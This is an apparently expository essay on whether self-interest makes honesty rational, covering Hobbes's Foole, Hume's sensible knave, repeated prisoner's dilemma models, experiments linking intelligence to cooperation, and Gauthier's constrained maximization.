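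Kavka's reconstruction concerns rules more than single acts. He asks whether prudent people should follow core moral rules as a policy, given how little they know about the risks and how much they could lose. But Kavka also stated the main objection to Hobbes, that it is rational to break a rule if the gain is large enough and the chance of discovery and punishment is small enough. In later work, he considered a policy of cheating only at "platinum opportunities", where the gains are vast and success is almost certain. He thought the policy probably wasn't worth adopting because these opportunities are so rare and people are so likely to imagine they have found one, though he didn't claim that they never occur.

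Hobbes's argument is harder to defend when the Foole will die soon. Robson imagines a Foole who expects to live three more months. If he cheats on a contract, he can spend the money on something that matters greatly to him, and he needs to hide the cheating only until he dies. Exclusion from society is not much of a threat to him. Robson therefore defends Hobbes's conclusion only against a Foole who has a long future to protect.

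Several critics think Hobbes has no adequate reply. Robson quotes Alan Zaitchik, who called the problems with Hobbes's reply "astoundingly obvious". Browne (2005), in *Morality and rationality*, argues that Hobbes never shows that the risk of losing other people's cooperation outweighs the benefits of selective cheating. Vanderschraaf is milder, finding the reply inconclusive because it depends on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the relevant facts, knows that the others know them, and so on. If a merchant cheats one customer and the rest of the town never hears of it, the town can't punish him. This difficulty is permanent in the case of Vanderschraaf's Invisible Foole, who can cheat without harming his reputation.

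### The sensible knave

In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a more ordinary opponent, the sensible knave, who wants society to survive and does not plan to seize a crown. He accepts that honesty is generally the best policy, and he thinks the wisest man follows that rule but takes advantage of all the exceptions. He counts a dishonest act as an exception when it makes him considerably richer without considerably damaging society.

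Hume thinks that self-interest favours virtue almost everywhere else. Drunkenness hurts the drinker, and people avoid a rude guest. Kindness is pleasant in itself and wins goodwill. Hume argues that a generous man loses no more than a miser, because each spends his money on satisfying a desire. Justice, which here mainly means respecting property and keeping promises, is different because society needs people in general to respect property, but not every person every time. The knave can therefore be generous, sober and good company, and steal only when nobody is likely to notice.

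The knave's good reputation makes it easier for him to go undetected. People are unlikely to audit a treasurer who has returned every spare penny for twenty years. The knave's victims may never discover that they have lost anything, whereas the Foole's partner may learn of the breach on the day the work falls due.

### Why "usually punished" does not mean "always unwise"

The word "usually" in the enforcement argument leaves room for exceptions, and an example with invented figures shows how much they can be worth to the knave. Suppose a trader has 100 chances to cheat. He gains 1,000 each time he cheats and loses 6,000 each time he is caught. In 80 of the sales the buyer will inspect the goods, and the risk of being caught is 90%. In the other 20 nobody will inspect them, and the risk is 2%.

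| Policy | Gains | Expected losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheat | 100,000 | 434,400 | −334,400 |
| Never cheat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat only when nobody inspects | 20,000 | 2,400 | +17,600 |

If a trader always cheats, buyers catch him about 72% of the time, so cheaters do usually suffer for it. A trader who can't tell the two kinds of sale apart should never cheat, because every sale carries that 72% risk for him. The knave can tell them apart, and as long as he doesn't misjudge too many, he does better than the honest man.

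To show that cheating is always unwise, a defender of honesty must argue either that the risk is too high in every case, not just on average, or that cheating harms the knave even when nobody finds out. Hume tries to find such a harm, and he also doubts that the knave will cheat only when it is safe.

### Hume's answers to the knave

Hume appeals mainly to peace of mind. Honest people want to be able to look back on their conduct with satisfaction, and he thinks decent people dislike treachery too much for any profit to make up for it. Treachery would still trouble them if the ring hid it, but it troubles only people who already dislike it. The knave can't gain the honest man's peace of mind just by noticing that it is pleasant, because it comes from caring about honesty.

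Robson tries to extend the argument from guilt. A man who starts breaking covenants feels very guilty at first, and the guilt accumulates. If he carries on, he gets used to it and breaks many more covenants, which raises his risk of discovery. If each breach carries a separate 2% risk, someone who stops after five has about a 10% chance of being discovered, while someone who commits fifty has about a 64% chance. So the Foole suffers either from guilt or, once the guilt fades, from his own recklessness. Robson also argues that a secret cheat may come to see everyone else as a cheat, which is a miserable way to live.

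Robson claims only that these drawbacks make cheating irrational for more people than Hobbes's argument covers. A man who has never felt much guilt avoids the early suffering, and if he is patient he can stop at five. He may also think well of his neighbours, because his method depends on their honesty.

Hume's warning about overreaching resembles the second half of Robson's argument. Knaves intend to cheat moderately and secretly, but they give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation and everyone's trust. Hume says that honest men often have the satisfaction of watching this happen, but they see only the knaves who fail. The successful ones look like honest men, so these cases don't show how often knavery ends badly. The warning is also about weakness of will, so the good reason it gives an impulsive man to avoid cheating altogether is much weaker for a disciplined one.

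Hume argues that even a successful knave is a dupe, because he gives up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". The best pleasures, in Hume's view, cost little or nothing, such as conversation, study, health and the beauty of nature. This is good advice for someone who steals to buy a second carriage, but it has less force against a man who embezzles to pay for his daughter's operation. It has no force against someone who doesn't value his own character.

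Hume admits that if a man thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer, it will be hard to find one that convinces him. If the man's heart doesn't rebel against the knave's maxims, he has lost a considerable motive to be virtuous, and Hume expects him to act accordingly. This admission is awkward for Hume, who had written a few paragraphs earlier that a moral theory is useful only if it can show that each duty is in everyone's true interest. But it follows from arguing from self-interest, because such an argument has to appeal to something the knave wants, and he doesn't want a clear conscience. Browne concludes that neither prudence nor moral feeling, as Hume describes them, can support strict honesty.

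In *De ladrones y reglas*, Tasset (2011) argues that critics make too much of the passage by reading it in isolation. In his view, Hume's wider work suggests that societies should gradually build institutions that reinforce morality. He cites an essay in which Hume endorses the maxim that anyone designing a government should assume that every man is a knave, even though this is false of most men. A constitution designed on this assumption has to leave the knave fewer safe opportunities to do wrong, but it doesn't have to change his mind.

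Institutions of this kind can deter the trader. If inspectors check a random fifth of the sales that buyers don't inspect, and always detect cheating in those they check, his risk of being caught in the sales buyers don't inspect rises from 2% to about 22%. His expected loss is then about 1,300 for a gain of 1,000, so he stops cheating. But someone has to pay the inspectors and make sure that they aren't knaves too. Such institutions also can't help a widow whose husband lent money to her old friend without telling anyone, if the friend quietly keeps it.

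## When does repeated dealing make honesty pay, and do intelligent people see it?

Inspectors cost money, and most people who keep their word to a neighbour or supplier do so without being inspected. One selfish reason is that they expect to need that neighbour or supplier again.

Hume described what happens without that expectation in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, in a passage that Vanderschraaf analyses as a game. Your corn is ripe today, mine will be ripe tomorrow, and each of us needs help to harvest it. We would both gain if I helped you today and you helped me tomorrow. But I know that neither of us cares about the other, and that you will have nothing to gain by helping me once your corn is in the barn. So I don't help you today, you don't help me tomorrow, and we both lose our harvests.

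Both farmers have reasoned correctly. If anything, their foresight ruins them, since a farmer who didn't foresee that his neighbour would fail to return the favour would have helped him, and at least one of the two harvests would have been saved.

But both farmers will have corn again next year. If you expect to need me then, you have a reason to turn up tomorrow, and if I know that, I have a reason to turn up today. Hume says that a person can learn to do another a service "without bearing him any real kindness", because he expects one in return. According to Vanderschraaf, Hobbes and Hume both thought that people who reason like the two farmers mistakenly treat one bargain as the only one that matters.

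### How much the future has to count

Whether next year's help outweighs today's saving depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts compared with this one. It is lower when the dealings are more likely to end or the player is more impatient. If there is a 95% chance of another round, and you value a point in the next round at 95% of a point now, δ is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9.

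Take the card game from earlier, with 5 points for defecting on a cooperator (T, for temptation), 3 each for mutual cooperation (R, for reward) and 1 each for mutual defection (P, for punishment). Suppose the other player cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. If you always cooperate, you get R in every round, which is worth

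R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

If you defect, you get T now and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold discount factor above which cooperation pays is 2/4, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. At 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 points and defection about 5.7, so a selfish player defects. A farmer who plans to sell up next spring may put this little weight on future dealings with his neighbours, so they have reason to be wary if they see that his farm is for sale.

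This calculation assumes that your partner always notices. A customer may not notice that a sack of flour is slightly underweight. Let d be the chance that she detects any one defection, and suppose that if she doesn't, she carries on as before. Defecting still gains T − R now. With probability d, it also costs R − P in every round after this one, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Honesty therefore pays when

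δ · d · (R − P) / (1 − δ) ≥ T − R

The table gives the minimum chance of detection needed for honesty to pay in the card game. The middle column assumes that δ is below 1 only because the dealings may end.

| Discount factor | Average number of rounds | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | every time |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | two times in three |
| 0.75 | 4 | one time in three |
| 0.9 | 10 | one time in nine |
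| 0.95 | 20 | one time in nineteen |

Someone who plans to cheat in every round faces the same threshold as someone who plans to cheat once, because each fraud brings the same gain and risk. So a miller would lose by cheating customers who keep coming back, even if they rarely weigh the flour, though he could cheat a passing traveller much more safely.

The formula also implies that honesty stops paying when the temptation is large enough. At a discount factor of 0.9, a cheat loses future gains worth 18 points. A single chance to gain more than 18 points by cheating is therefore worth taking, even if his partner is certain to find out.

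Intelligence could affect both the discount factor, δ, and the chance of detection, d. *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects* (Anomaly and Jones, 2020) reviews evidence that people with higher intelligence test scores put more weight on the future, for instance when they choose between $50 today and $75 in a year. Patience raises δ, which favours honesty. But a clever dealer can also hide things better, which lowers d. If a dealer with a discount factor of 0.9 cuts his chance of detection from 20% to 10%, cheating becomes profitable. A slightly higher discount factor, 0.91, would make him honest again. If he cuts the chance to 2%, though, his discount factor has to be about 0.98, which implies a relationship of fifty rounds, and few business relationships last that long. The repeated game therefore doesn't settle whether cleverness makes a selfish person more honest, because that depends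 on whether his patience increases enough to offset his greater skill at concealment.

### Where the reasoning breaks down

Suppose the farmers know that their tenth harvest will be their last. In the tenth year they are back in Hume's original story, so neither helps. Since neither will help in the tenth year whatever happens, neither has a reason to earn goodwill in the ninth, and so on back to today. Gregory Kavka and the philosopher Brian Skyrms used this argument against Hobbes. Nobody lives long enough to make a million covenants, so death alone seems to guarantee a last round.

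Skyrms pointed out that the argument works only if the limit and everyone's rationality are common knowledge. If people are unsure about either, the reasoning may never start. Neighbours who reason less well or know less about each other could therefore bring in harvests that perfectly rational, fully informed ones would lose.

Mistakes are a more common problem. Grim trigger punishes an accident as harshly as a fraud. If each of two honest partners has a 1% chance per round of slipping up or seeming to, about 37% of such pairs will still be cooperating after fifty rounds. Vanderschraaf notes that in a community that never forgave anyone, everyone would end up guilty of something and cooperation would stop.

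The economist Robert Sugden proposed a more forgiving rule. An offender regains his good standing by cooperating for a set number of rounds while the people he meets defect against him. Sugden proved that nobody gains by departing from this rule if everyone else follows it and people care enough about the future, even when they occasionally make mistakes. But forgiveness reduces the penalty for cheating. In the card game, one round of penance deprives the offender of the 3 points he would otherwise have received. At a discount factor of 0.9, that penalty deters him only if his victims detect about 74% of his frauds, compared with 11% under grim trigger. A community that wants to forgive honest mistakes therefore has to detect a much larger share of frauds or make the penance longer.

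Honesty also pays only if other people treat you better for being honest than for cheating. If everyone else always cheats, you do best by cheating too, so universal cheating is as stable as universal honesty. At the other extreme, if everyone cooperates whatever you do, a selfish person does best by always cheating. Infinitely many other patterns between these extremes are also stable, including some in which certain people regularly exploit others. A newcomer can't easily tell whether the people around him would punish a cheat or tolerate one, since both kinds of people behave identically until somebody cheats. Hobbes assumed without argument that the Foole lives among people who punish cheats.

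Hume's farmers know each other. In a town, you may cheat a different person every week, and you lose by it only if your next partner has heard that you cheated the last one. Gaylord and D'Andria ran a computer simulation in which agents swapped blacklists of known cheats whenever they met. The agents who cooperated with everyone not on their list did better over time than the cheats. But every agent in the simulation told the truth about who had cheated. When Vanderschraaf let cheats put their innocent victims on the lists, the honest agents started punishing those victims, and the cheats did better than the honest agents.

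Credit bureaus partly solve this problem. A shop accepts a stranger's card because everyone knows that passing the bureau's checks means good standing. The system could collapse if lenders sent in too many false reports. So cooperation can fail when people have too much common knowledge, such as which round is the last, or too little to tell who the cheats are.

### The Invisible Foole

A bureau can only record the name that a customer gives. Vanderschraaf imagines an "Invisible Foole", who is Hobbes's Foole with the shepherd's ring, which can also make him look like someone else. Disguised as your neighbour, he makes a bargain with you, takes what you owe him and vanishes when his own turn comes. You then blame your neighbour. Real people get fairly close to this power when they wear a mask to mug someone on a badly lit street or buy goods with a stolen card number.

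The Invisible Foole cares only about things like money and other people's labour, so Plato's argument about the health of the soul won't persuade him. Vanderschraaf offers two arguments that the Foole may still have a selfish reason to be honest.

One reason for honesty is that the power to hide may not last. A man can lose a ring of invisibility, or its magic can run out. In Thucydides' history, the people of Melos warn the Athenians that those who abuse their power may suffer terribly if they lose it, and Athens did later lose it. Suppose a community forgives ordinary cheats who have done their penance, but never again cooperates with anyone it discovers has used a ring to cheat. Then the Invisible Foole does best by being honest, provided that the chance of discovery in each round and the discount factor are both high enough.

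In the card game with a discount factor of 0.9, a lifetime of honesty is worth 30 points. If the ring has a 2% chance each round of failing and exposing everything its wearer has done, he can expect about 29 points from cheating once and then reforming, slightly less than from honesty. But he can expect about 44 from cheating in every round. The community can't punish a hundred frauds more severely than one, so a man who has already cheated once has little reason to stop. Cheating in every round remains more profitable than honesty until the chance of discovery reaches 11% a round.

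Vanderschraaf's other argument works even if the ring never fails. Victims who don't know whom to blame may lose patience and stop cooperating altogether. The people they let down may do the same, and distrust may spread until nobody will bargain with anyone, including the Invisible Foole. He profits from other people's honesty, so he should be careful not to destroy it.

The threat of spreading distrust gives people a strong reason to be honest in a very small community, but hardly any in a large city. The assumption most favourable to the argument is that every victim turns against everyone for good after a single bad experience. The number of embittered people then roughly doubles each round. In a group of sixteen, cooperation collapses after about four rounds, and a cheat with a discount factor of 0.9 gets about 24 points, compared with 30 if he stays honest. In a city of a million, the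 collapse takes about twenty rounds, and he gets about 45.

Both arguments also depend on what the Invisible Foole knows about other people. A rule that nobody ever forgives ring users can't deter him if he has never heard of it, and he has no reason to assume that the people he meets will punish him that way. The community also needs reliable shared knowledge to tell who is in good standing. Vanderschraaf accepts that both arguments are inconclusive, for much the same reasons as Hobbes's reply to the ordinary Foole. He claims only that, under the right conditions, an undetectable cheat can have good selfish reasons to be honest. He also doubts that any philosopher has yet fully reconciled justice with self-interest.

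### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

Economists can test whether people see the value of future dealings by paying them to play the prisoner's dilemma. In 2008 the economist Garett Jones compared experiments that researchers had run at different American universities, using each university's average admission test scores as a measure of its students' intelligence. According to Kanazawa and Fontaine's *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, he found that players at the higher-scoring universities reached mutual cooperation more often in repeated games. But universities differ in many other ways, and students at the higher-scoring ones may also be richer or more likely to know one another.

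Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos avoided this problem by sorting students within one university, in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019). Their experiments involved 792 people, nearly all of them students who had never taken a course in game theory. On the first day, participants took Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Two days later, those with higher scores played in one session and those with lower scores in another, without knowing how the experimenters had divided them.

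Each student played a prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous partner. Each got 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner. When a partnership ended, the computer assigned new partners, and play continued this way for 45 minutes.

The two groups cooperated at about the same rate in the first few partnerships. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group but stayed at around 40% in the lower-scoring group.

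Proto and colleagues estimate that by the last five partnerships, 44% of the lower-scoring students were defecting in every round. This was a mistake, because a strategy that cooperated and punished defection would have earned 28% more against the mix of players in their own sessions. In the higher-scoring group, fewer than 5% always defected. Quicker players had fitted more rounds into the 45 minutes, so part of this gap could reflect practice. But when the team compared the groups after equal numbers of rounds, it still found that 43% of the lower-scoring group always defected, compared with 21% of the higher-scoring group.

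Lower-scoring students were also more likely to defect right after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 units but risked losing 23 in each later round. Proto and colleagues compare this with "goal neglect", in which someone can state a rule but still fails to follow it. They also tried a stag hunt, a game in which nobody can gain even briefly by abandoning a partner who cooperates, and the two groups did equally well. So the lower-scoring students could recognise a good joint outcome and stick to it, but had trouble when that meant passing up a small immediate gain.

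Further sessions lowered the chance of another round from 75% to 50%. Cooperation was then low in both groups, apart from one session of higher-scoring students. The formula above doesn't predict this. With these payoffs, grim trigger needs a discount factor of only 0.08, so cooperation could have been stable in either version. But a player might also meet someone who always defects. At 75%, a player does better to start by cooperating if she thinks that at least 16% of the others will cooperate as long as she does. At 50%, she needs to think that at least 38% will. The higher-scoring students apparently stopped cooperating when it became riskier.

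The same team repeated the experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg and found a similar split (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos 2022, *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*). Test scores again made no difference to people's first choice, but higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate faster. This time the team also put some students into groups with mixed scores. In the first twenty partnerships, lower-scoring groups cooperated about 22% less often than mixed groups, and higher-scoring groups about 10% more often. After that, the higher-scoring groups lost their lead over the mixed groups, but the lower-scoring groups stayed behind.

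In the original study, the team had already seen lower-scoring students improve in mixed groups. In *How clever people help societies work together better*, Sofianos, Rustichini and Proto wrote that the mixing benefited everyone. In Heidelberg, though, lower-scoring students earned more in mixed groups than among themselves, while higher-scoring students earned less. The higher-scoring students were also less likely to cooperate again after a partner defected than they were among other high scorers.

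The 2022 paper explains this harshness with a model in which players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their strategies. Players gradually adopt whichever strategy earns the most. As mistakes become more common, players shift from forgiving strategies to grim trigger, and from both to constant defection, because they gain less from being patient with people who often make mistakes. On this account, the higher-scoring students were harsher in response to the mistakes of the people they played with.

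Players' expectations about their partners also matter. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners had scored lower. Accurate information about the other player did harm here, much as knowing which round is the last does in theory.

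Anomaly and Jones count four experiments that compared pairs of players in repeated games by their average test score. Cooperation rose with the score in all four, though one result was not statistically significant, and much of the evidence from repeated games comes from one team. They stress that this is a finding about pairs. An intelligent player with an unreliable partner has no particular reason to cooperate, and they say that smarter people "aren't nicer as a rule".

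### When there is no next round

If intelligent people cooperate because they see that it benefits them, they should stop when it doesn't. Kanazawa and Fontaine tested this in 2013 with 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. Each played the prisoner's dilemma once, alone in a room, against someone they would never meet. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the card game. Afterwards each took a 33-question intelligence test.

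Of those who scored at or below the median, 53% cooperated, compared with 37% of those above it. In a statistical model using exact scores, each extra IQ point was associated with about 4% lower odds of cooperating.

Kanazawa and Fontaine explain the result by evolution. They argue that early humans rarely or never dealt anonymously with someone they would not meet again, so people tend to behave as if a partner might remember them. On this theory, more intelligent people more easily grasp that their partner in the experiment can't remember them. To check this, they had half the players choose in front of a video of a man who seemed to be playing the same game. He couldn't see them, but 56% of these players cooperated, compared with 35% of those facing a blank screen. The video seemed to affect the lower-scoring players more, but that difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't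 support the part of the theory about intelligence.

The experiment is too small to be strong evidence. Only 30 people scored above the group's median, and if four more of them had cooperated, the two groups would have been almost level. On its own, the gap between 53% and 37% could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the players had above-average scores, so the experiment compared bright people with very bright ones.

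Other studies disagree with this result or find no effect of intelligence. Kanazawa and Fontaine themselves cite a 2009 experiment by Burks and colleagues in which one player moved first and the other responded. More intelligent first movers were more cooperative, though the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for willingness to take risks. According to Proto and colleagues, more intelligent second movers in that experiment gave more to partners who had been generous and less to partners who had not. A 2012 study of Chinese children by Han and colleagues found that intelligence made no difference to how they behaved in three standard games about sharing and contributing. The more intelligent children were more generous only in a version where the players swapped roles, so that the child who divided the money would later be the one receiving it.

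### Morality or good calculation?

In their summary for LSE Business Review, Proto and colleagues attribute cooperation to "insightful self-interest" rather than to warm feelings or good norms. Their data mostly fit this explanation. The more intelligent students were no more cooperative at the start, before they had learned what paid, and they stopped cooperating when partnerships became short. In a questionnaire, they were no more likely than the others to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

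The team also sorted students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. Agreeable students cooperated about 10% more in the first round, but the difference later became small. Intelligence had no effect in the first round and a large effect later. If kindness makes people cooperate with a stranger before they know whether they will benefit, then the agreeable students showed more kindness than their peers, but the more intelligent students did not.

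Calling their cooperation mere calculation may still be slightly unfair to the higher-scoring students. They were better at keeping to a cooperative plan when they could have gained a little by abandoning it. Most people would count that steadiness as part of being trustworthy, even in someone who made the plan for selfish reasons.

But the repeated games tested that steadiness under very favourable conditions. Players saw exactly what their partner had done after every round, so every defection was detected. A clever player could gain by being patient, but not by hiding a defection. To find out how intelligent people treat a partner they can safely cheat, an experimenter would have to let players hide some defections and see whether the higher-scoring group still cooperated 80% or 90% of the time.

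## Is it rational to become someone who does not cheat?

So far the selfish person has judged one act, or one series of acts, at a time. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier proposed that the selfish person should first ask what kind of character it pays to have. People choose whom to deal with partly by character, so his character affects which bargains they offer him before he has done anything to them.

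Suppose a retired baker wants to rent out her shop for a tenth of the takings but can't check them. She will look for a tenant who wouldn't cheat her even though he could. If she can tell that an applicant would cheat whenever it was safe, he won't get the shop. He may end up poorer than the honest applicant without ever having made a choice that was bad for him.

Gauthier contrasted the straightforward maximizer, who always does whatever best serves his own interest at the moment of choice, with the constrained maximizer, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when cheating them would benefit her more. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) gives a simplified version of Gauthier's two-part definition. A constrained maximizer is willing to do her share of a joint plan if the plan is roughly fair to her and leaves her no worse off than if everyone looked after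 himself. She actually does her share only if, given how likely the others are to do theirs, she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. In the card game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she cooperates if she thinks the other player's chance of cooperating is above one in three. A straightforward maximizer defects even if he is certain that the other player will cooperate.

In a repeated game, constrained and straightforward maximizers can look alike. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that both would play tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move. But in a known last round, only the constrained maximizer still cooperates, if she expects her partner to be one too. Two farmers who recognised each other as constrained maximizers would bring in their tenth and final harvest, so the backward reasoning from a failed last harvest would never start.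 McClennen adds that her disposition benefits her through the opportunities it opens, not through the choices she makes once she has them.

### When the disposition pays

If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and with no one else. According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that an early version of the argument assumed people could see each other's dispositions in this way. Gauthier then assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but without certainty.

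The argument now depends on three numbers. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer mistakes him for another constrained maximizer and he exploits her. Gauthier's sample payoffs, multiplied by three to remove the fractions, are 3 for exploiting someone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 when nobody cooperates and 0 for being exploited.

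Everyone starts from the 1 point that people get when nobody cooperates. A constrained maximizer gains a point if she meets another and they recognise each other, and loses a point if a cheat fools her, so she can expect

1 + rp − (1 − r)q

A straightforward maximizer gains two points whenever he fools a constrained maximizer, so he can expect

1 + 2rq

The first amount is larger when rp is greater than (1 + r)q, which means that

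p/q > (r + 1)/r

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed | If p is 90%, q must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 43% |
| 50% | 3 | 30% |
| 25% | 5 | 18% |
| 10% | 11 | 8% |
| 1% | 101 | 0.9% |

The required ratio never falls below 2. So even in a town where nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, the disposition benefits someone only if two constrained maximizers recognise each other more than twice as often as a cheat fools one. If people can't tell at all who is a constrained maximizer, p and q are equal and the disposition never benefits anyone who has it.

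People also lose by becoming constrained maximizers when too few other people are constrained. If p is 80% and q is 20%, the ratio is 4, and constrained maximizers do better only once they make up more than a third of the population. The required ratio also rises with the gain from cheating. With the card game's payoffs and half the population constrained, it has to exceed 2.5. If exploiting a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 5, it would have to exceed 5.

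Gauthier's formula treats r as a fixed fact about other people. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argues that the formula therefore applies only to a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also choosing what sort of people to be, a newcomer has to predict their choices while they try to predict his, and the formula provides no method for doing that.

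It also assumes that cooperators can exclude the cheats they spot, which often isn't possible. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who all agree not to take steroids. If one of them suspects a single rival of breaking the agreement, he can't dope against that rival and race clean against the others. Similarly, sailors who have paid for a lighthouse can't easily stop another sailor from steering by it, and if they pay someone to stop him, they are paying for enforcement again. Eroğlu (2026), in *On the Possibility of Ex-Ante Constrained Maximization*, argues that it can still be rational to build the lighthouse first, and that those who benefit then have an obligation to contribute. That may be right, but a straightforward maximizer will use the light and ignore the obligation unless the builder has some way to make him pay.

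### Can a rational disposition lead to an irrational act?

Suppose the conditions do hold, and the baker has judged her tenant correctly and handed over the keys. At the end of the year he could underreport the takings and leave town without facing any consequences. His honest disposition got him the shop, but he already has that benefit when he decides whether to cheat.

Gauthier answered that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986), Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle, because the act inherits its rationality from the disposition. Parfit rejected such reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber's threats no longer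 work on him. Although it was rational to take the drug, what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

On Parfit's view, a self-interested person might therefore do well to become honest, but each honest act that left them worse off would still be a mistake. Darwall explains that this isn't a contradiction because acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts, and the first can benefit you even when the second harms you.

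Darwall traces the dispute between Parfit and Gauthier to their different starting points. Parfit starts with the aim that your own life go as well as possible and judges acts and dispositions by it separately, so he has no reason to expect the two judgments to match. Gauthier starts with a picture of a fully rational person and counts an act as rational if such a person would be disposed to choose it. But Darwall sees a tension in this position, because Gauthier also relies on the aim of maximizing utility, which threatens to undermine his case for acts that don't maximize it.

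Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) raises the same difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you in the morning, and you may then change your mind, so you seem to need only the intention. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking would only make you ill. If you are rational you won't drink, and since you can foresee this, you can't intend to.

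The tenant is in much the same position. The shop corresponds to the million, and paying the full tenth corresponds to drinking the toxin. If he is purely self-interested and sees far enough ahead, he may be unable to form the honest intention that would get him the shop, though a less reflective man might form it easily.

The Inheritance Principle also has an alarming consequence for threats. If it is rational to be disposed to retaliate because this deters attack, the principle implies that it is rational to retaliate even after deterrence has failed, when doing so would be ruinous and bring no benefit. Gauthier accepted this conclusion in a 1984 paper on nuclear deterrence, though he later changed his view of threats.

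Gauthier's defenders have tried to do without the principle. Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, reports the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's objection that once your partner has cooperated, you would do best to switch back to straightforward maximization. Dean replies that if a policy is the best one for a certain situation, it is perverse to conclude that it has become wrong when the only change is that the situation has arisen. He adds that constrained maximizers face their hardest cases only when somebody has misread somebody else, whereas straightforward maximizers do badly even when they understand each other perfectly.

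Dean's reply works if we judge a policy as a whole. But the tenant's honesty benefited him when he was applying for the shop, and by the time he has to pay the rent, those benefits are all in the past. A man who cares only about his own future still needs a reason to honour the policy then.

MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, asks what the disposition could be. If it is a psychological mechanism that the agent can't switch off, it causes her to cooperate but doesn't make cooperating rational. If it is instead a change in what she wants, cooperating is rational, but only because she now prefers it, so she is no longer constraining herself. McClennen's idea of resolute choice is close to this second account. His agent adopts a plan and then prefers to carry it out because it is her plan, even though she would have preferred to cheat if she had considered only the outcomes. He thinks having preferences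 that depend on context in this way can be useful, and therefore rational.

The constrained maximizer may be answering a different question from the straightforward maximizer. In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden compares constrained maximization to "team reasoning", in which people ask "What should we do?" before asking what each should do alone. In his example, one footballer is passing and another is running to receive. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, an 11% chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. Players who think as a team go right at once, because that is best for the team. But a player who asks only what he should do given what he expects of the other gets no answer, because going right is best for him only if the other does too, and the other faces the same problem.

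The footballers' case shows that individual reasoning can fail people who want exactly the same thing. But neither footballer gains by running the wrong way after the other has gone the right way, whereas the tenant gains by underreporting. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier later decided that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and turned to the assurance game, in which each player would rather cooperate as long as the other does. Starting from that game makes cooperation much easier to defend, but only for people who have already stopped wanting to exploit each other.

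Parfit seems to be right about the single act, if rationality means serving one's own interest. But to predict how a clever person will behave, it matters more whether she can drop her disposition to be honest when it stops serving her interest than whether we call her later acts rational. If she can't drop it, she will go on being honest with the baker whatever we call her acts. If she can, she never really had the disposition, and someone who could read her well would have seen that.

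### Faking it

The formula gives every cheat the same chance of fooling people, which is unrealistic. Suppose again that half the population are constrained maximizers, with p at 80% and q at 20%. A constrained maximizer can expect 1.3 points and an ordinary cheat 1.2, but a cheat who can pass for honest 40% of the time can expect 1.4. Anyone who can pass for honest more than 30% of the time does better as a cheat than as a constrained maximizer.

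Cleverness might also help an honest person by making her harder to fool. If cheats never fooled her and nothing else changed, she could expect 1.4 points, the same as the talented cheat gets by fooling people two times in five. To do better than the cheat, she would also need to find other honest people more easily, which depends partly on how well they can tell that she is honest.

Gauthier also compared only two policies, but a self-interested person has others. Such a person could keep his agreements with anyone who judges his intentions well and cheat everyone else, which is roughly what Hume's sensible knave does. Browne concludes that Gauthier never shows that constrained maximization serves a person's interests better than the policies of the Foole and the knave. It is hard to see how Gauthier could show this for a knave who is good at hiding his dishonesty.

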